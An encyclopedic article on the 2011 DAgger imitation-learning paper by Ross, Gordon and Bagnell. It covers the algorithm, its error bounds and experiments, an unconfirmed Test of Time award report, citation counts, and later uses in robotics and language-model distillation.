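# The reception of the DAgger paper in awards, citations, research and teaching

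## What the 2011 paper proposed and showed

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011) is a machine-learning paper by Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and J. Andrew (Drew) Bagnell. It appeared in the proceedings of the 14th International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Statistics (AISTATS). The paper introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an algorithm for imitation learning, in which a system learns to act from an expert's behavior instead of from a reward. The expert may be a person, a planning program or another model. The system learns a policy, a rule that maps what it observes to what it does.

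All three authors worked at Carnegie Mellon University, Ross and Bagnell in the Robotics Institute and Gordon in the Machine Learning Department. Ross was still a doctoral student, and his thesis, *Interactive Learning for Sequential Decisions and Predictions*, followed in 2013. The announcement of his defense lists Bagnell as chair of the committee and Gordon as a member. *No-Regret Reductions for Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) had already presented the same algorithm and experiments.

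### Why copying an expert can fail

Behavior cloning, the simplest way to imitate an expert, uses ordinary supervised learning on recordings of the expert at work to predict the expert's action from the observation. Bagnell's *An Invitation to Imitation* (2015) treats Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN (1989) as the founding case. ALVINN was a small neural network that turned camera images into steering angles for a real vehicle.

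Supervised learning assumes that the examples in training and the examples in use come independently from the same distribution. A program that reads postcodes comes close to meeting that assumption, since its answer on one envelope has no effect on the next envelope. A driving policy doesn't meet it, because how it steers changes the next camera image. A person drives down the middle of the road, so nearly every recorded image shows the road from the middle. Sooner or later the cloned policy steers a little differently from the person, and the car moves off center. The camera image now looks unlike most of the training data, so another mistake becomes more likely. That mistake takes the car closer to the edge, where the person almost never went, and often the car ends up off the road. This is usually called compounding errors.

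Bagnell uses a video-game version of the task to rule out the more familiar explanations for the failure. A linear model was good enough to predict the steering. Its error on held-out data was close to its error on the training data, so overfitting was not the cause. The policy kept failing even with a very large training set, because more laps of good driving contain very little information about how to get back to the middle of the track.

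Let T be the horizon, the number of steps in the task, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. If the cloned policy has an error rate of ε on the states that the expert visits, its expected total cost is at most T²ε above the expert's. One factor of T arises because the probability of at least one mistake over T steps is at most about Tε. The other arises because a single early mistake may spoil nearly all the remaining steps.

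No general proof can improve on that quadratic growth, because there are problems in which it really happens. Matti Kääriäinen gave one in 2006, which Daumé III, Langford and Marcu (2009), in *Search-based Structured Prediction*, restate as a theorem. A classifier predicts a sequence of yes-or-no labels, each from the label before it. In training it always receives the correct previous label and errs at rate ε; in use it receives its own previous answer. The expected number of wrong labels is then

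T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2.

This is the expected number of wrong labels if one mistake flips every later label until a second mistake flips them back. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, it is about 4.7, compared with 0.1 if mistakes were independent. On very long sequences it approaches T/2, the number expected from random guessing.

### Remedies before DAgger

Kääriäinen's example comes from structured prediction, the prediction of connected outputs such as the letters of a word, where one prediction can help with the next. Daumé III and colleagues had a remedy for that field, an algorithm called SEARN. It starts with a policy that reads the right answers off the training labels. In every round, SEARN runs its current policy over the training data, tries each possible action at each state, lets the current policy finish the sequence, and records how much worse each action turned out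 than the best one. It trains a new classifier on these differences, then combines it with the old policy so that the new classifier makes each decision with a small probability and the old policy makes it otherwise. The initial policy's influence fades over the rounds, and SEARN drops it at the end.

The theory behind this requires very small steps, with a blending probability of 1/T³ and 2T³ ln T rounds. For T = 100, that is about nine million rounds. Daumé III and colleagues call these settings pessimistic, and in practice they tuned the blending probability on development data.

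*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) took up the same problem in imitation learning. It introduced the T²ε bound and two algorithms meant to improve on it. One of them, forward training, learns a separate policy for each time step. The first policy learns to copy the expert's first action. The system then runs that policy for one step, hands control to the expert, and uses the expert's next action to train the second policy, and so on. Each policy therefore trains on the kind of states it will encounter in use. However, a drive of a thousand steps needs a thousand policies, and the method produces nothing usable until the last one is trained.

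Their second algorithm, SMILe (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning), is closer to SEARN. It starts with the expert in full control and shifts a little probability to a newly trained policy in each round. Its guarantee requires on the order of T² log T rounds. The resulting policy chooses at random from a set of policies at each step, and some of them are worse than others.

The diagnosis, the quadratic bound and the idea of training on states the learner itself reaches were in print before 2011. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell added a way to train a single deterministic policy, usable at every step, in a number of rounds roughly proportional to T. They also found a much shorter way to prove a guarantee, through online learning.

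### The algorithm

In its plain form DAgger runs as follows.

1. The expert performs the task. The states along the way, each paired with the expert's action, form the first dataset.
2. Supervised learning fits a policy to that dataset. Up to here this is behavior cloning.
3. The new policy performs the task, mistakes included. For every state that it reaches, the expert supplies the action that the expert would have taken there. The system records this answer and does not execute it.
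4. The new pairs join the old ones, and supervised learning fits the next policy to the whole collection.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat for a set number of rounds. The user keeps whichever policy does best in validation.

In the driving example, a drift toward the edge of the road now produces useful data, because the image from there is paired with the expert's steering back to the middle. The old data stay in the collection, so the next policy keeps what the earlier ones learned.

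DAgger can also let the expert share control while collecting data. In round i, the expert takes each step with probability βᵢ and the current policy takes it otherwise, with the expert labeling every state either way. This helps because the first policies are poor and, left alone, may spend most of their time in states that a decent policy would never visit. β can be 1 in the first round and 0 afterward, or it can shrink geometrically (1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on). The guarantee only requires that the average of β over the rounds goes to zero.

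Unlike behavior cloning, DAgger needs the expert to stay available throughout training. If the expert is a planning program, this takes computing time. A human expert teaching a policy to drive has to keep giving the right steering angle while the policy steers the car somewhere else. In the abstract of his thesis, Ross argues that this requirement is unavoidable because no learning algorithm can guarantee good performance in general without some interaction.

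### The link to online learning, and the two bounds

In each round of online learning, the learner makes a choice before seeing that round's loss function, which can change between rounds in any way, even a hostile one. An algorithm is "no-regret" if its average loss approaches that of the best single choice in hindsight. Follow-the-Leader, a simple strategy for this setting, always picks the choice that would have done best over all previous rounds.

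Ross and colleagues treat each round of DAgger as a round of this game. The learner chooses a policy, and the loss function is the imitation error on the states that round's policy visits. Fitting a policy to the pooled dataset is then Follow-the-Leader. If the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), Follow-the-Leader is no-regret, and its average regret shrinks roughly as 1/N over N rounds.

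The proof averages each policy's error on its own states over the N rounds. By the no-regret property, this average is at most the error of the best single policy on the pooled states, plus a regret term that vanishes as N grows. The best of the N policies cannot do worse than their average, so at least one of them imitates the expert well on the states it visits itself, which behavior cloning does not ensure. Any other no-regret algorithm could replace Follow-the-Leader, and this is the "reduction" in the paper's title.

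A learner with low error on the states it visits itself has a better bound on its cost. If its error on those states is ε, its total cost over T steps is at most uTε above the expert's, where u is the most that one mistake can add to the remaining cost when the expert takes over right after it. The proof starts with the expert in control of the whole task and gives the learner one more step at a time. Each of the T handovers adds at most u times the probability of a mistake at that step.

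If T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound for behavior cloning allows an extra cost of 100² × 0.001 = 10, out of a possible 100. The other bound, uTε, allows only 0.1 when u = 1, but it also allows 10 when u = 100, and the advantage is gone. The advantage therefore depends largely on whether mistakes can be repaired. If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is, but u may be as large as T if one mistake can ruin everything that follows.

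The comparison also slightly favors DAgger, because ε is the error on the expert's states for behavior cloning but the error on the learner's own states in the uTε bound. A policy that errs once in a thousand on the expert's states may err far more often on its own, and reaching 0.001 there can be harder, since the learner's states include unusual ones that its early versions reached by mistake. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, DAgger guarantees an extra cost of at most uTε plus a constant, where ε is now the error of the best available policy on the pooled states. That constant does not grow with T, but in the example it could easily be larger than 0.1. Bagnell describes the guarantee as two alternatives, in which either the supervised problem becomes too hard to solve or some round yields a policy with about Tε mistakes. Later theory has further revised the comparison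 with behavior cloning.

Ross and colleagues concede that their requirement on the learner, a strongly convex loss or a no-regret method, is a stronger assumption than earlier reductions made. Four years later, Bagnell knew of formal results only for learners such as linear predictors, kernel machines and Gaussian processes, which excludes neural networks. He reported that DAgger also worked remarkably well outside the proven cases.

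### The three experiments

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) tried DAgger on two video games and a handwriting task. They ran it for 20 rounds on each, always with linear models as the underlying learner. Ross and Bagnell had used the same two games the year before.

In Super Tux Kart, a 3D racing game, the policy had to steer a kart at fixed speed using a screen image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. The expert was a human with a joystick. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off anywhere, and the game then returns it to the center. Each round added one lap of data, about 1,000 data points. Behavior cloning did not improve with more laps, and Bagnell gives its average as three to four falls per lap. With SMILe, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell after five rounds, and after 15 rounds DAgger had produced a policy that never let the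 kart fall.

In the Super Mario Bros. experiment, the expert was a near-optimal planner that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. The learner chose which of four buttons to press using only features of the recent screen images and of Mario's state and actions. The score was the average distance Mario covered on randomly generated stages of an easy level, which were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. DAgger reached 3,030 when β halved each round and 2,980 when the expert was in control only in the first round. It beat SMILe, and it beat SEARN at every blending rate tested.

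Behavior cloning stagnated here too. The planner always jumps well before an obstacle, so its recordings contain no examples of what to do right up against one, and the cloned Mario got stuck there. With all the iterative methods, Mario got into that situation during training and learned to get out of it. The small gain from mixing control may have arisen because the expert, acting some of the time, got Mario unstuck, so the early rounds gathered more varied data.

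The handwriting task used about 6,600 words split into ten parts, and each part was used once for testing after training on the other nine. The policy predicted each word one letter at a time, using its prediction for the previous letter as an extra input. Accuracy per letter was 82% for a classifier that ignored the neighboring letter, 83.6% for ordinary supervised training with the correct previous letter supplied, and 85.5% for DAgger.

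The gap was much narrower than in the games, and DAgger had no clear lead over SEARN, the best existing method, which did about as well when its blending rate was high. Ross and colleagues explain that only a small part of the input, the previous letter, depends on the policy's own behavior, so errors have less chance to compound. The strongest evidence for DAgger in 2011 came from tasks where actions change what the learner sees next, namely one race track and one easy level of a platform game.

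## The reported Test of Time award and the citation counts

No conference page located so far confirms the report that the DAgger paper won an AISTATS Test of Time award. The report could still be right, because the public record of AISTATS prizes has gaps, most importantly in 2021, when a paper from 2011 would have been due for the award.

### The award record since 2021

A Test of Time award goes to an older paper that has had a lasting impact. AISTATS (2022) describes its award as one for "a paper from 10 years ago", and every known winner was published 10 years before it received the award.

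| Award year | Result | Paper's AISTATS year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | No award found | 2011, if there was one |
| 2022 | J. Zico Kolter and Tommi Jaakkola, *Approximate Inference in Additive Factorial HMMs with Application to Energy Disaggregation* | 2012 |
| 2023 | Andreas Damianou and Neil Lawrence, *Deep Gaussian Processes* | 2013 |
| 2024 | Rajesh Ranganath, Sean Gerrish and David Blei, *Black Box Variational Inference* | 2014 |
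| 2025 | Chen-Yu Lee, Saining Xie, Patrick Gallagher, Zhengyou Zhang and Zhuowen Tu, *Deeply-Supervised Nets* | 2015 |
| 2026 | Main winner not established; honorable mention for Andrew Gordon Wilson and colleagues, *Deep Kernel Learning* | 2016 |

The conference's site confirms the winners for 2022 to 2024, the last two in AISTATS's *Test of Time Award* (2023) and AISTATS's *Test of Time Award* (2024). For 2025, the evidence comes from universities. UC San Diego (2025) announced the prize for *Deeply-Supervised Nets* on May 5, and NYU, where Xie teaches, congratulated him on the same award. The official page, AISTATS's *Test of Time Award* (2025), was last compiled on April 15 and has only "To be announced" under each of its three prizes, so an official page can lack a prize that the conference later gave.

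NYU's headline *Professor Andrew Gordon Wilson Honored with AISTATS 2026 Test of Time Award* overstates the result, since the text below it says that he received an honorable mention. The ten-year rule suggests that the main prize that year went to a paper from 2016.

AISTATS's *Paper Awards* (2021) lists only a best paper and a best student paper, both new that year. AISTATS's *Program Schedule* (2021) covers three days in April, with three invited talks, twelve oral sessions and five poster sessions, but no Test of Time session. Both pages carry a compilation date of February 2023. That date is little evidence that the organizers had checked for missing prizes by then, because a site can rebuild its pages automatically without anyone looking at the contents.

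The best lead pointing the other way is a menu item on the virtual site that AISTATS ran for people attending online. The 2021 edition of that site, AISTATS (2021), lists "ToT Awards" between "Papers" and "Sponsors", and ToT usually stands for Test of Time. The corresponding item in AISTATS (2025) is just "Awards", so the organizers may have chosen the 2021 label because they had a Test of Time winner to announce. The label may equally be an unused part of a template. The page behind the item has not been found. It is the most likely place for an answer, especially since, according to the published schedule, the live version was on the virtual site, where a late addition would have appeared.

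It isn't clear whether the prize existed in 2021. The 2022 announcement begins "This year, AISTATS features a Test of Time Award", which sounds as if the prize was new. But the 2023 page begins with the same words, and by then the prize was at least a year old.

### Prizes in 2011 and the authors' other awards

The DAgger paper did not win a prize at the 2011 conference either. According to AISTATS's *Notable Paper Awards*, the organizers chose seven Notable Papers from more than 270 submissions, based on technical contribution, presentation and overall significance. Each received an award at the conference and a short published discussion by another researcher. DAgger is not among the seven, and PMLR's *Proceedings of the Fourteenth International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Statistics* (2011) lists it under "Regular Papers", on pages 627 to 635. A recording of the conference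 talk on *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* is online.

Geoffrey Gordon, the paper's second author, was one of the volume's three editors. He had two other papers in it, also regular ones. Nothing in the record indicates that his role as editor affected the prize selection, though an editor's own paper would have been an awkward choice.

A paper's absence from the Notable list is very weak evidence about whether it will later win the Test of Time award. Damianou (2023) recalls that *Deep Gaussian Processes* was not a notable paper in its year, but it won the award a decade later. His co-author Lawrence had a Notable Paper in 2011 on a different subject.

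The authors' biographies offer weak evidence against the report. Drew Bagnell is now chief scientist of Aurora, a self-driving vehicle company he co-founded. Aurora's *Drew Bagnell* lists best paper awards at three conferences (ICML, RSS and ICRA), a teaching award from Carnegie Mellon and the 2024 AAAI Classic Paper Award, but no AISTATS award. An AISTATS award would have fitted beside the AAAI prize, which also honors older work, but company biographies are selective and this one may have left it out. Mila's *Geoff Gordon* describes Gordon's university posts and research interests, and offers little evidence either way.

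Bagnell's award from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) was for another paper, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which he wrote with Brian Ziebart, Andrew Maas and Anind Dey. Inverse reinforcement learning is a different approach to imitation, in which the system works out what reward the expert seems to be pursuing instead of copying the expert's actions. AAAI picks the winner from the papers of one of its own past conferences, so DAgger, an AISTATS paper, was not eligible.

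No original source for the Test of Time report has been found. Someone may have confused the award with the AAAI prize, which Bagnell did win for an old, influential paper on learning from experts. This is a guess, and a genuine 2021 announcement that can no longer be found would explain the report equally well.

### Citation counts

In March 2026, one aggregator page listed 2,980 citations for the DAgger paper, an average of about 200 a year over the fifteen years since publication. The yearly rate may have been rising or falling. The total is best read as roughly three thousand, because citation databases often disagree about the same paper and can differ by a lot.

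The citation counts differ partly because the databases differ in what they count as a citing document. Google Scholar crawls the web and includes theses, preprints and technical reports along with published papers, so its totals tend to be the highest. Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two other large databases, have their own sources and rules for recognizing a reference. The totals also keep growing, so counts are hard to compare without dates.

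The other difficulty is deciding which references point to the same work. The 2010 version of the DAgger paper had a different title, beginning *No-Regret Reductions*, and the preprint also exists under the 2011 title. The proceedings list "Geoffrey Gordon" and "Drew Bagnell" as authors, while the preprint record lists "Geoffrey J. Gordon" and "J. Andrew Bagnell". Many databases link references to papers using permanent identifiers called DOIs, but PMLR, the series that publishes the proceedings, does not assign them. A database then has to match on titles and names, which differ between the versions.

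If a database fails to match a paper's preprint with its proceedings version, it keeps two records and divides the citations between them. Suppose 2,000 papers cite the proceedings version and 1,000 others cite the preprint. A database that merges the records shows 3,000 citations, while one that doesn't shows 2,000 on the record most people will look at. A database can also count a citing paper twice if it holds both the preprint and the published version of that paper.

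A correct merger would still leave out citations of *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, the separate 2010 paper in which Ross and Bagnell set out the quadratic bound. Someone who wants a reference for compounding errors can reasonably cite either the 2010 or the 2011 paper, so the 2011 total leaves out some of the credit given to this line of research.

In *Rejection ≠ Failure*, a post on a forum about peer review, Joanne wrote that the 2025 Test of Time winner had over 3,000 citations on Google Scholar. DAgger has a similar number, though the two figures may come from different databases. The similarity makes the award report believable, but it is not evidence that the award happened.

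### A ranking that resembles a prize

Paper Digest's *Most Influential AISTATS Papers (2025-09 Version)* (2025) ranks the top 15 papers from each year of the conference. A program builds the list from citations in research papers and granted patents and updates it frequently, and no committee reads the papers. Paper Digest warns that the list may omit winners of best paper awards.

In the March 2026 edition, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* ranks third for 2011. ML Anthology's *AISTATS 2011* lists 106 papers, so third place is in the top 3%. The 2010 paper by Ross and Bagnell ranks fourth for its year. A reader in a hurry could easily mistake the DAgger entry for an award from the conference, because it has a line headed "Recognition", a certificate number and a downloadable PDF certificate.

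The entry also gives an "impact factor" of 9, which is Paper Digest's own score and is unrelated to the journal measure of that name. The top paper of 2011 also has a 9, so the score is too coarse to distinguish first place from third.

That top paper is *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* by Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), which showed that a very simple kind of artificial neuron works as well as or better than the smoother kind then in common use. It was not a Notable Paper either. If AISTATS gave a Test of Time award in 2021, the committee had at least one other very strong candidate from 2011. High citations alone would not have led it to choose DAgger.

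Unlike a raw citation count, a rank within one conference year compares papers that have had the same time to collect citations, but it doesn't correct for the size of the field. A paper on neural networks or robot learning has had far more potential citers since 2011 than an equally good paper on, say, ranking methods, because the first two fields now have many more researchers.

The two citation counts also don't show whether a research team ran DAgger on a robot, only listed it as related work, or cited it to argue against it. AAAI's criteria for its Classic Paper Award are broader. They include starting a new research area, leading to important applications and being useful to other fields, and heavy citation is only one of six examples of impact. Citation counts miss some influence entirely, since an engineer who learns the algorithm in a course and builds it into a product may never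 write a paper.

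## How later research used the paper

Some later research teams ran DAgger itself, on a robot or in a simulator. Others kept only the idea of training on on-policy data, meaning data from states that the learner reaches. A few papers mention DAgger only as background to the problem of compounding errors. Most variants reduce one of the algorithm's practical difficulties: the expert has to label many states, a half-trained policy has to control the machine, and the policy has to be retrained each round on all the data collected so far.

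### A drone in a forest

In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012), including Bagnell, applied DAgger with few changes to a real aircraft, after its earlier use on video games. The drone weighed 420 grams and flew forward at a fixed speed, while a linear model steered it left or right using images from its single camera. A pilot flew the demonstrations and then labeled the drone's own flights with a joystick.

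In a park with about one tree per 12 by 12 meters, the drone averaged around 50 meters between failures after three rounds. In a much denser forest, it averaged about 40 meters, compared with about 80 for the pilot. It avoided more than 680 trees over a total of 3.4 kilometers of outdoor flights. In the park, 61% of failures involved obstacles outside the camera's narrow view or leaves and branches that were hard to make out, and more rounds of DAgger could do little about either problem. The outdoor tests compared successive rounds but didn't include behavior cloning on an equal amount of data, so some of the improvement may come from more flying.

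Labeling was awkward for a person. The drone ignored the joystick, so the pilot couldn't feel the effect of a command and tended to turn too hard. Ross and colleagues added a line on the screen showing roughly where the command would have taken the drone. The pilot also reacted late, so they replayed the recordings afterward at a third of the speed for labeling.

Safety was harder to reconcile with the algorithm. DAgger requires data from every state the policy reaches, including the moments before a crash, but the pilot took over or forced a landing to save the drone. Ross and colleagues argue that the guarantee still holds if the learner can find a policy that stays within the safe region. Their changes made the flights safer and improved the labels, but did not reduce the pilot's work.

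### Replacing the person with a simulated expert

A program can label states indefinitely if it can determine the right action in each one. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) built such a program for simulated city driving in *Learning by Cheating*. Their teacher model received an overhead map with the exact positions of lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians. Researchers call this privileged information because a real car would not have it. The student model drove using only one forward-facing camera, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left".

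Chen and colleagues trained the student first by behavior cloning on recorded drives and then "via DAgger", with the teacher as the expert. Using the teacher removes the human labor, and a crash in a simulator does no damage.

They also measured how much the on-policy data helped. In a town and weather that the student had not trained on, a student that simply copied the teacher succeeded 16% of the time, and on-policy data raised this to 64%. On-policy data helped much less when the teacher supplied the right path for all four possible commands at once, instead of only the command in force. The student then reached 96% without on-policy data and 100% with it.

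The same approach soon reached walking robots. The 2024 survey *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* traces it from the driving work to *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2020). There, the teacher learned to walk in simulation by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. It had exact information about the ground and the robot's contact with it, while the student had only the readings of its joint and motion sensors over time. Lee and colleagues say they trained the student with DAgger. As the student walked in simulation, the teacher supplied an action and its internal summary of the terrain for each state, and the student learned to reproduce both.

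The finished controller ran two four-legged robots through four 60-minute missions in an underground robotics competition without a failure. Lee and colleagues also tested the method without the privileged teacher, with a shorter memory, and without the gradually harder terrain. These tests don't measure how much DAgger contributed to the success, because none of them replaced it with behavior cloning.

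*VIRAL* (Xue, Ben and colleagues, 2025) did make that comparison, on a humanoid robot that walks between two tables, puts down one object and picks up another. The teacher acted in half of the simulated environments, as in behavior cloning, and the student acted in the other half, as in DAgger. The teacher supplied the target action in both. With cloning alone, the training error fell faster, but the policy could not correct its own mistakes and did poorly on the real robot. The mixture trained slightly more slowly but performed much better in use.

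The student trained on 64 graphics processors and ran on the real robot with no further training. It succeeded in 54 of 59 consecutive attempts (92%) and took 20.2 seconds per cycle. A human operator with over 1,000 hours of practice controlled the same robot remotely and had no failures, taking 21.4 seconds per cycle. A beginner succeeded 73% of the time.

Other humanoid projects use the algorithm in a form even closer to the original. *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025) cites the 2011 paper for its camera-based student and prefers DAgger to cloning for the reason that paper gave. *Humanoid Horizon* (2026) keeps the random sharing of control. The teacher initially acts with probability 0.998, which then decays exponentially. The system stores at most 100,000 examples, so it avoids training on an ever-growing dataset.

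### Letting a person take over

Crumpled clothes and tight-fitting parts are difficult to simulate well enough, so a person often still has to supply the corrections for tasks that involve them. In *HG-DAgger* (HG stands for "human-gated"), Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) let the person decide when to supply them. The policy drives the car until the person judges the situation unsafe. The person then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control. Only the actions taken while the person is driving are added to the dataset.

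Kelly and colleagues argue that this produces fewer but better labels. People steer by watching how the car responds, and under DAgger the car may not respond to them at all. If control switches at random between the person and the policy, the steering feels delayed. In their simulations, DAgger's performance became unstable in later rounds, when the policy had more of the control, and they suspect that the human labels had deteriorated.

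Kelly and colleagues also tested HG-DAgger in a real car, with simulated parked cars as obstacles. Behavior cloning had one collision and left the road six times, DAgger had one of each, and HG-DAgger had neither. They warn that they had too little road data for firm conclusions. HG-DAgger reduces the labeling work and the danger, but someone has to watch constantly and react fast. It also collects no labels for states where the person saw no need to step in, so the 2011 paper's guarantee does not directly apply.

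HG-DAgger clearly builds on the 2011 paper but is not included in its citation count. Kelly and colleagues credit DAgger by name but cite Ross and Bagnell's 2010 paper, which came before the algorithm.

Robot researchers were still using human-gated correction in 2026. *DeMaVLA* (2026) applies it to a robot that folds clothes, and uses how often people take over to judge whether more correction data would help. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) uses HG-DAgger as a baseline for a method in which people step in earlier.

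Correcting a robot can still take a lot of human work. For *Pixel-UMI* (2026), an operator corrected a two-armed robot as it folded a box and hung up a jacket. Each task took two rounds of 60 successful corrected runs, for a total of 240 across both tasks. After each round, the main version of the policy trained from scratch on the original human demonstrations and all the robot data so far, much as DAgger did in 2011. *Pixel-UMI* also examined whether to keep the stretches that the robot performed by itself or only the corrections. This choice does not arise in the original algorithm, because the expert labels every state.

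*RoboPrompt* (2026) reduces the labor by having the person steer the robot only occasionally. It filters the steered runs and uses them as training data for the next round. With the general-purpose robot model π0.5, each round raised the success rate on inserting bread, hanging a cup and pushing a ball, and reduced how much the person had to steer in the next round. Two other kinds of policy improved in the same way on the bread task.

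*Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025) avoids retraining the original policy by training a second policy whose output is added to the first one's actions. This works only if the original policy is passable, and the paper recommends starting to collect corrections once that policy succeeds at least 10% to 20% of the time.

### From labeled sequences to text generation

In sequence prediction, consulting the expert can take almost no effort because the training labels already contain the right answers, as in the 2011 handwriting task. Researchers call SEARN and related algorithms "learning to search" methods because the policy builds its output one decision at a time.

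*Curriculum-Based Neighborhood Sampling For Sequence Prediction* (2018) cites DAgger only as background to a different method. It describes AggreVaTe, a 2014 method by Ross and Bagnell, as an extension of DAgger. DAgger counts how often the learner disagrees with the expert. AggreVaTe measures how bad the final result would be if the expert finished the task after the learner's action, so harmless mistakes count for less than serious ones.

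LOLS, another member of the family, is designed to handle poor experts. It judges an action by finishing the sequence with either the expert or the learned policy, chosen with equal probability. *Learning to Search Better Than Your Teacher* (2015) reports that, with a poor expert, this did substantially better than always using the expert to finish. LOLS also updates its policy continually and needs to keep only the latest version, so it doesn't have to retrain on all the collected data.

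*Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models* (Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell, 2015) extended the idea to forecasting. A model that predicts one step ahead can forecast further by taking its own predictions as input, but its errors then build up. The paper's method, Data as Demonstrator, uses the recorded series as the expert. The series contains the true value at each later step, so the method can correct a forecast that has drifted without further input from a person. As in the DAgger paper, the guarantee comes from a reduction, in this case from forecasting to imitation learning.

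Text is harder to correct this way. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained text generators partly on their own output. Early in training, the model receives the true previous word, and later it mostly receives the word it generated. They present this as a curriculum from easy to hard. However, the training target is still the next word of the original text. If the original is "She closed the door" and the model has generated "She quietly", the target is "the", but a good continuation would be "closed".

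*Autoregressive Knowledge Distillation through Imitation Learning* (Lin, Wohlwend and colleagues, 2020) points to this gap and fills it with a second model, the teacher. In distillation, a student model is trained to match the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually larger. Here the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the teacher is the expert. Unlike a fixed text, the teacher can continue any sentence the student has begun.

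The researchers first checked that the teacher could repair the student's work, because an expert that performs poorly in the states the learner reaches would be of little use. On a German-to-English task, the student's translations scored 28.6 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, and the teacher's scored 33.8. When the student began each translation and the teacher finished it, the score was 31.4, more than halfway from the student's score to the teacher's.

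Lin and colleagues credit DAgger for the principle of training on the student's own states, but drop the aggregation because a growing dataset makes every round require more computation. Their method makes one small update on each batch of text, some of it from the student, before moving to the next. The theory allows this for strongly convex losses, because such updates, called online gradient descent, are also no-regret. For neural networks, Lin and colleagues rely on experience. Their students scored 1.4 to 4.8 points higher than models trained without a teacher, and ran up to 14 times faster than the teacher.

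### On-policy distillation of language models

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to pretrained language models in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*. Like Lin and colleagues, they cite the 2010 paper for the mismatch between training and use, and the 2011 paper for the remedy. They describe distillation as imitation learning "with an interactive expert", and note that on-policy methods were popular in robotics but rarely used to distill text generators.

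One training step goes as follows.

1. The student receives a prompt, such as a mathematics problem, and generates a complete answer, mistakes included.
2. Each position in the answer is a state, made up of the prompt and the tokens so far.
3. The teacher processes the same text and gives, for each position, its own probabilities for the next token. The student's answer stays as it is, just as the drone ignored the pilot's joystick.
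4. A loss function measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's at each position, and an update brings them closer.

The student then answers new prompts, and the old answers can be discarded. Agarwal and colleagues use a parameter λ to set the share of training text that the student generates. At λ = 0 the method is ordinary distillation on a fixed dataset, and at λ = 1 the student generates all the text. They start with a student that already has some training, because the teacher's feedback on incoherent text is of little use.

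The teacher model had about 3 billion parameters, and the student models had between 77 million and 800 million. Averaged over the students, on-policy training improved performance 2.1 times as much as the usual distillation methods did in summarization, 1.7 times as much in translation and 1.9 times as much in arithmetic reasoning.

In October 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published an article that made the method easy to copy. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* "draws inspiration" from DAgger and builds directly on Agarwal and colleagues. The teacher's role is somewhat different, because it grades the student's chosen token instead of providing a better one. The penalty for a token is

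log(student's probability) − log(teacher's probability).

If the student gave its token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.05, the penalty is log 10, or about 2.3. There is no penalty if both gave it 0.5. In one example, the student's reasoning about a puzzle with ice cubes in a frying pan did not account for the ice melting. The heavy penalties were on the tokens that began a wrong line of thought. The final answer was wrong but received no penalty, because it was predictable from the preceding text.

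The article's main test used an 8-billion-parameter student model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The student scored 60% on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, after training on 400,000 prompts with answers recorded from another model. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised its score to 70%. Thinking Machines estimates that reaching 70% by training on more recorded answers would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation. The higher figure includes the computation used to generate those answers, and both figures depend on extrapolating a trend to two million prompts.

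The article reproduces the Qwen team's own results, which do not depend on that extrapolation. The two lower rows show what each method achieved after the initial distillation.

| Training | AIME'24 | GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation on recorded answers | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

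Reinforcement learning typically gives the model one score per answer, while distillation gives it a score from the teacher for every token, which helps explain the tenfold saving. But distillation can only pass on a skill that the teacher already has. In another of the article's experiments, a model went through reinforcement learning and then taught a copy of itself from before that training, which caught up in 7 to 10 times fewer steps. That figure doesn't count the steps needed to train the teacher.

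The teacher can also be an earlier version of the student. Thinking Machines trained a model on company documents, and its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation from the original model brought the score back to 83%, and the model kept the new knowledge.

Like DAgger, these methods use on-policy data and an expert that can answer in any state, but they do not build up a growing dataset. The expert is a model, and a bad answer in training harms nobody. Large developers now use the technique routinely. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten specialized teachers, which gave token-by-token guidance on the student's own output. It recommends the Thinking Machines article for the reasoning behind the method. Engineers who read that article will come across DAgger, but may well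 never cite it.

Researchers have also returned to DAgger for language-model agents, which use tools and work through a task over many turns. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) apply the algorithm to these agents to deal with compounding errors. *UOPD* (2026) has the teacher step in during an agent's run based on uncertainty, and cites both HG-DAgger and the 2011 paper.

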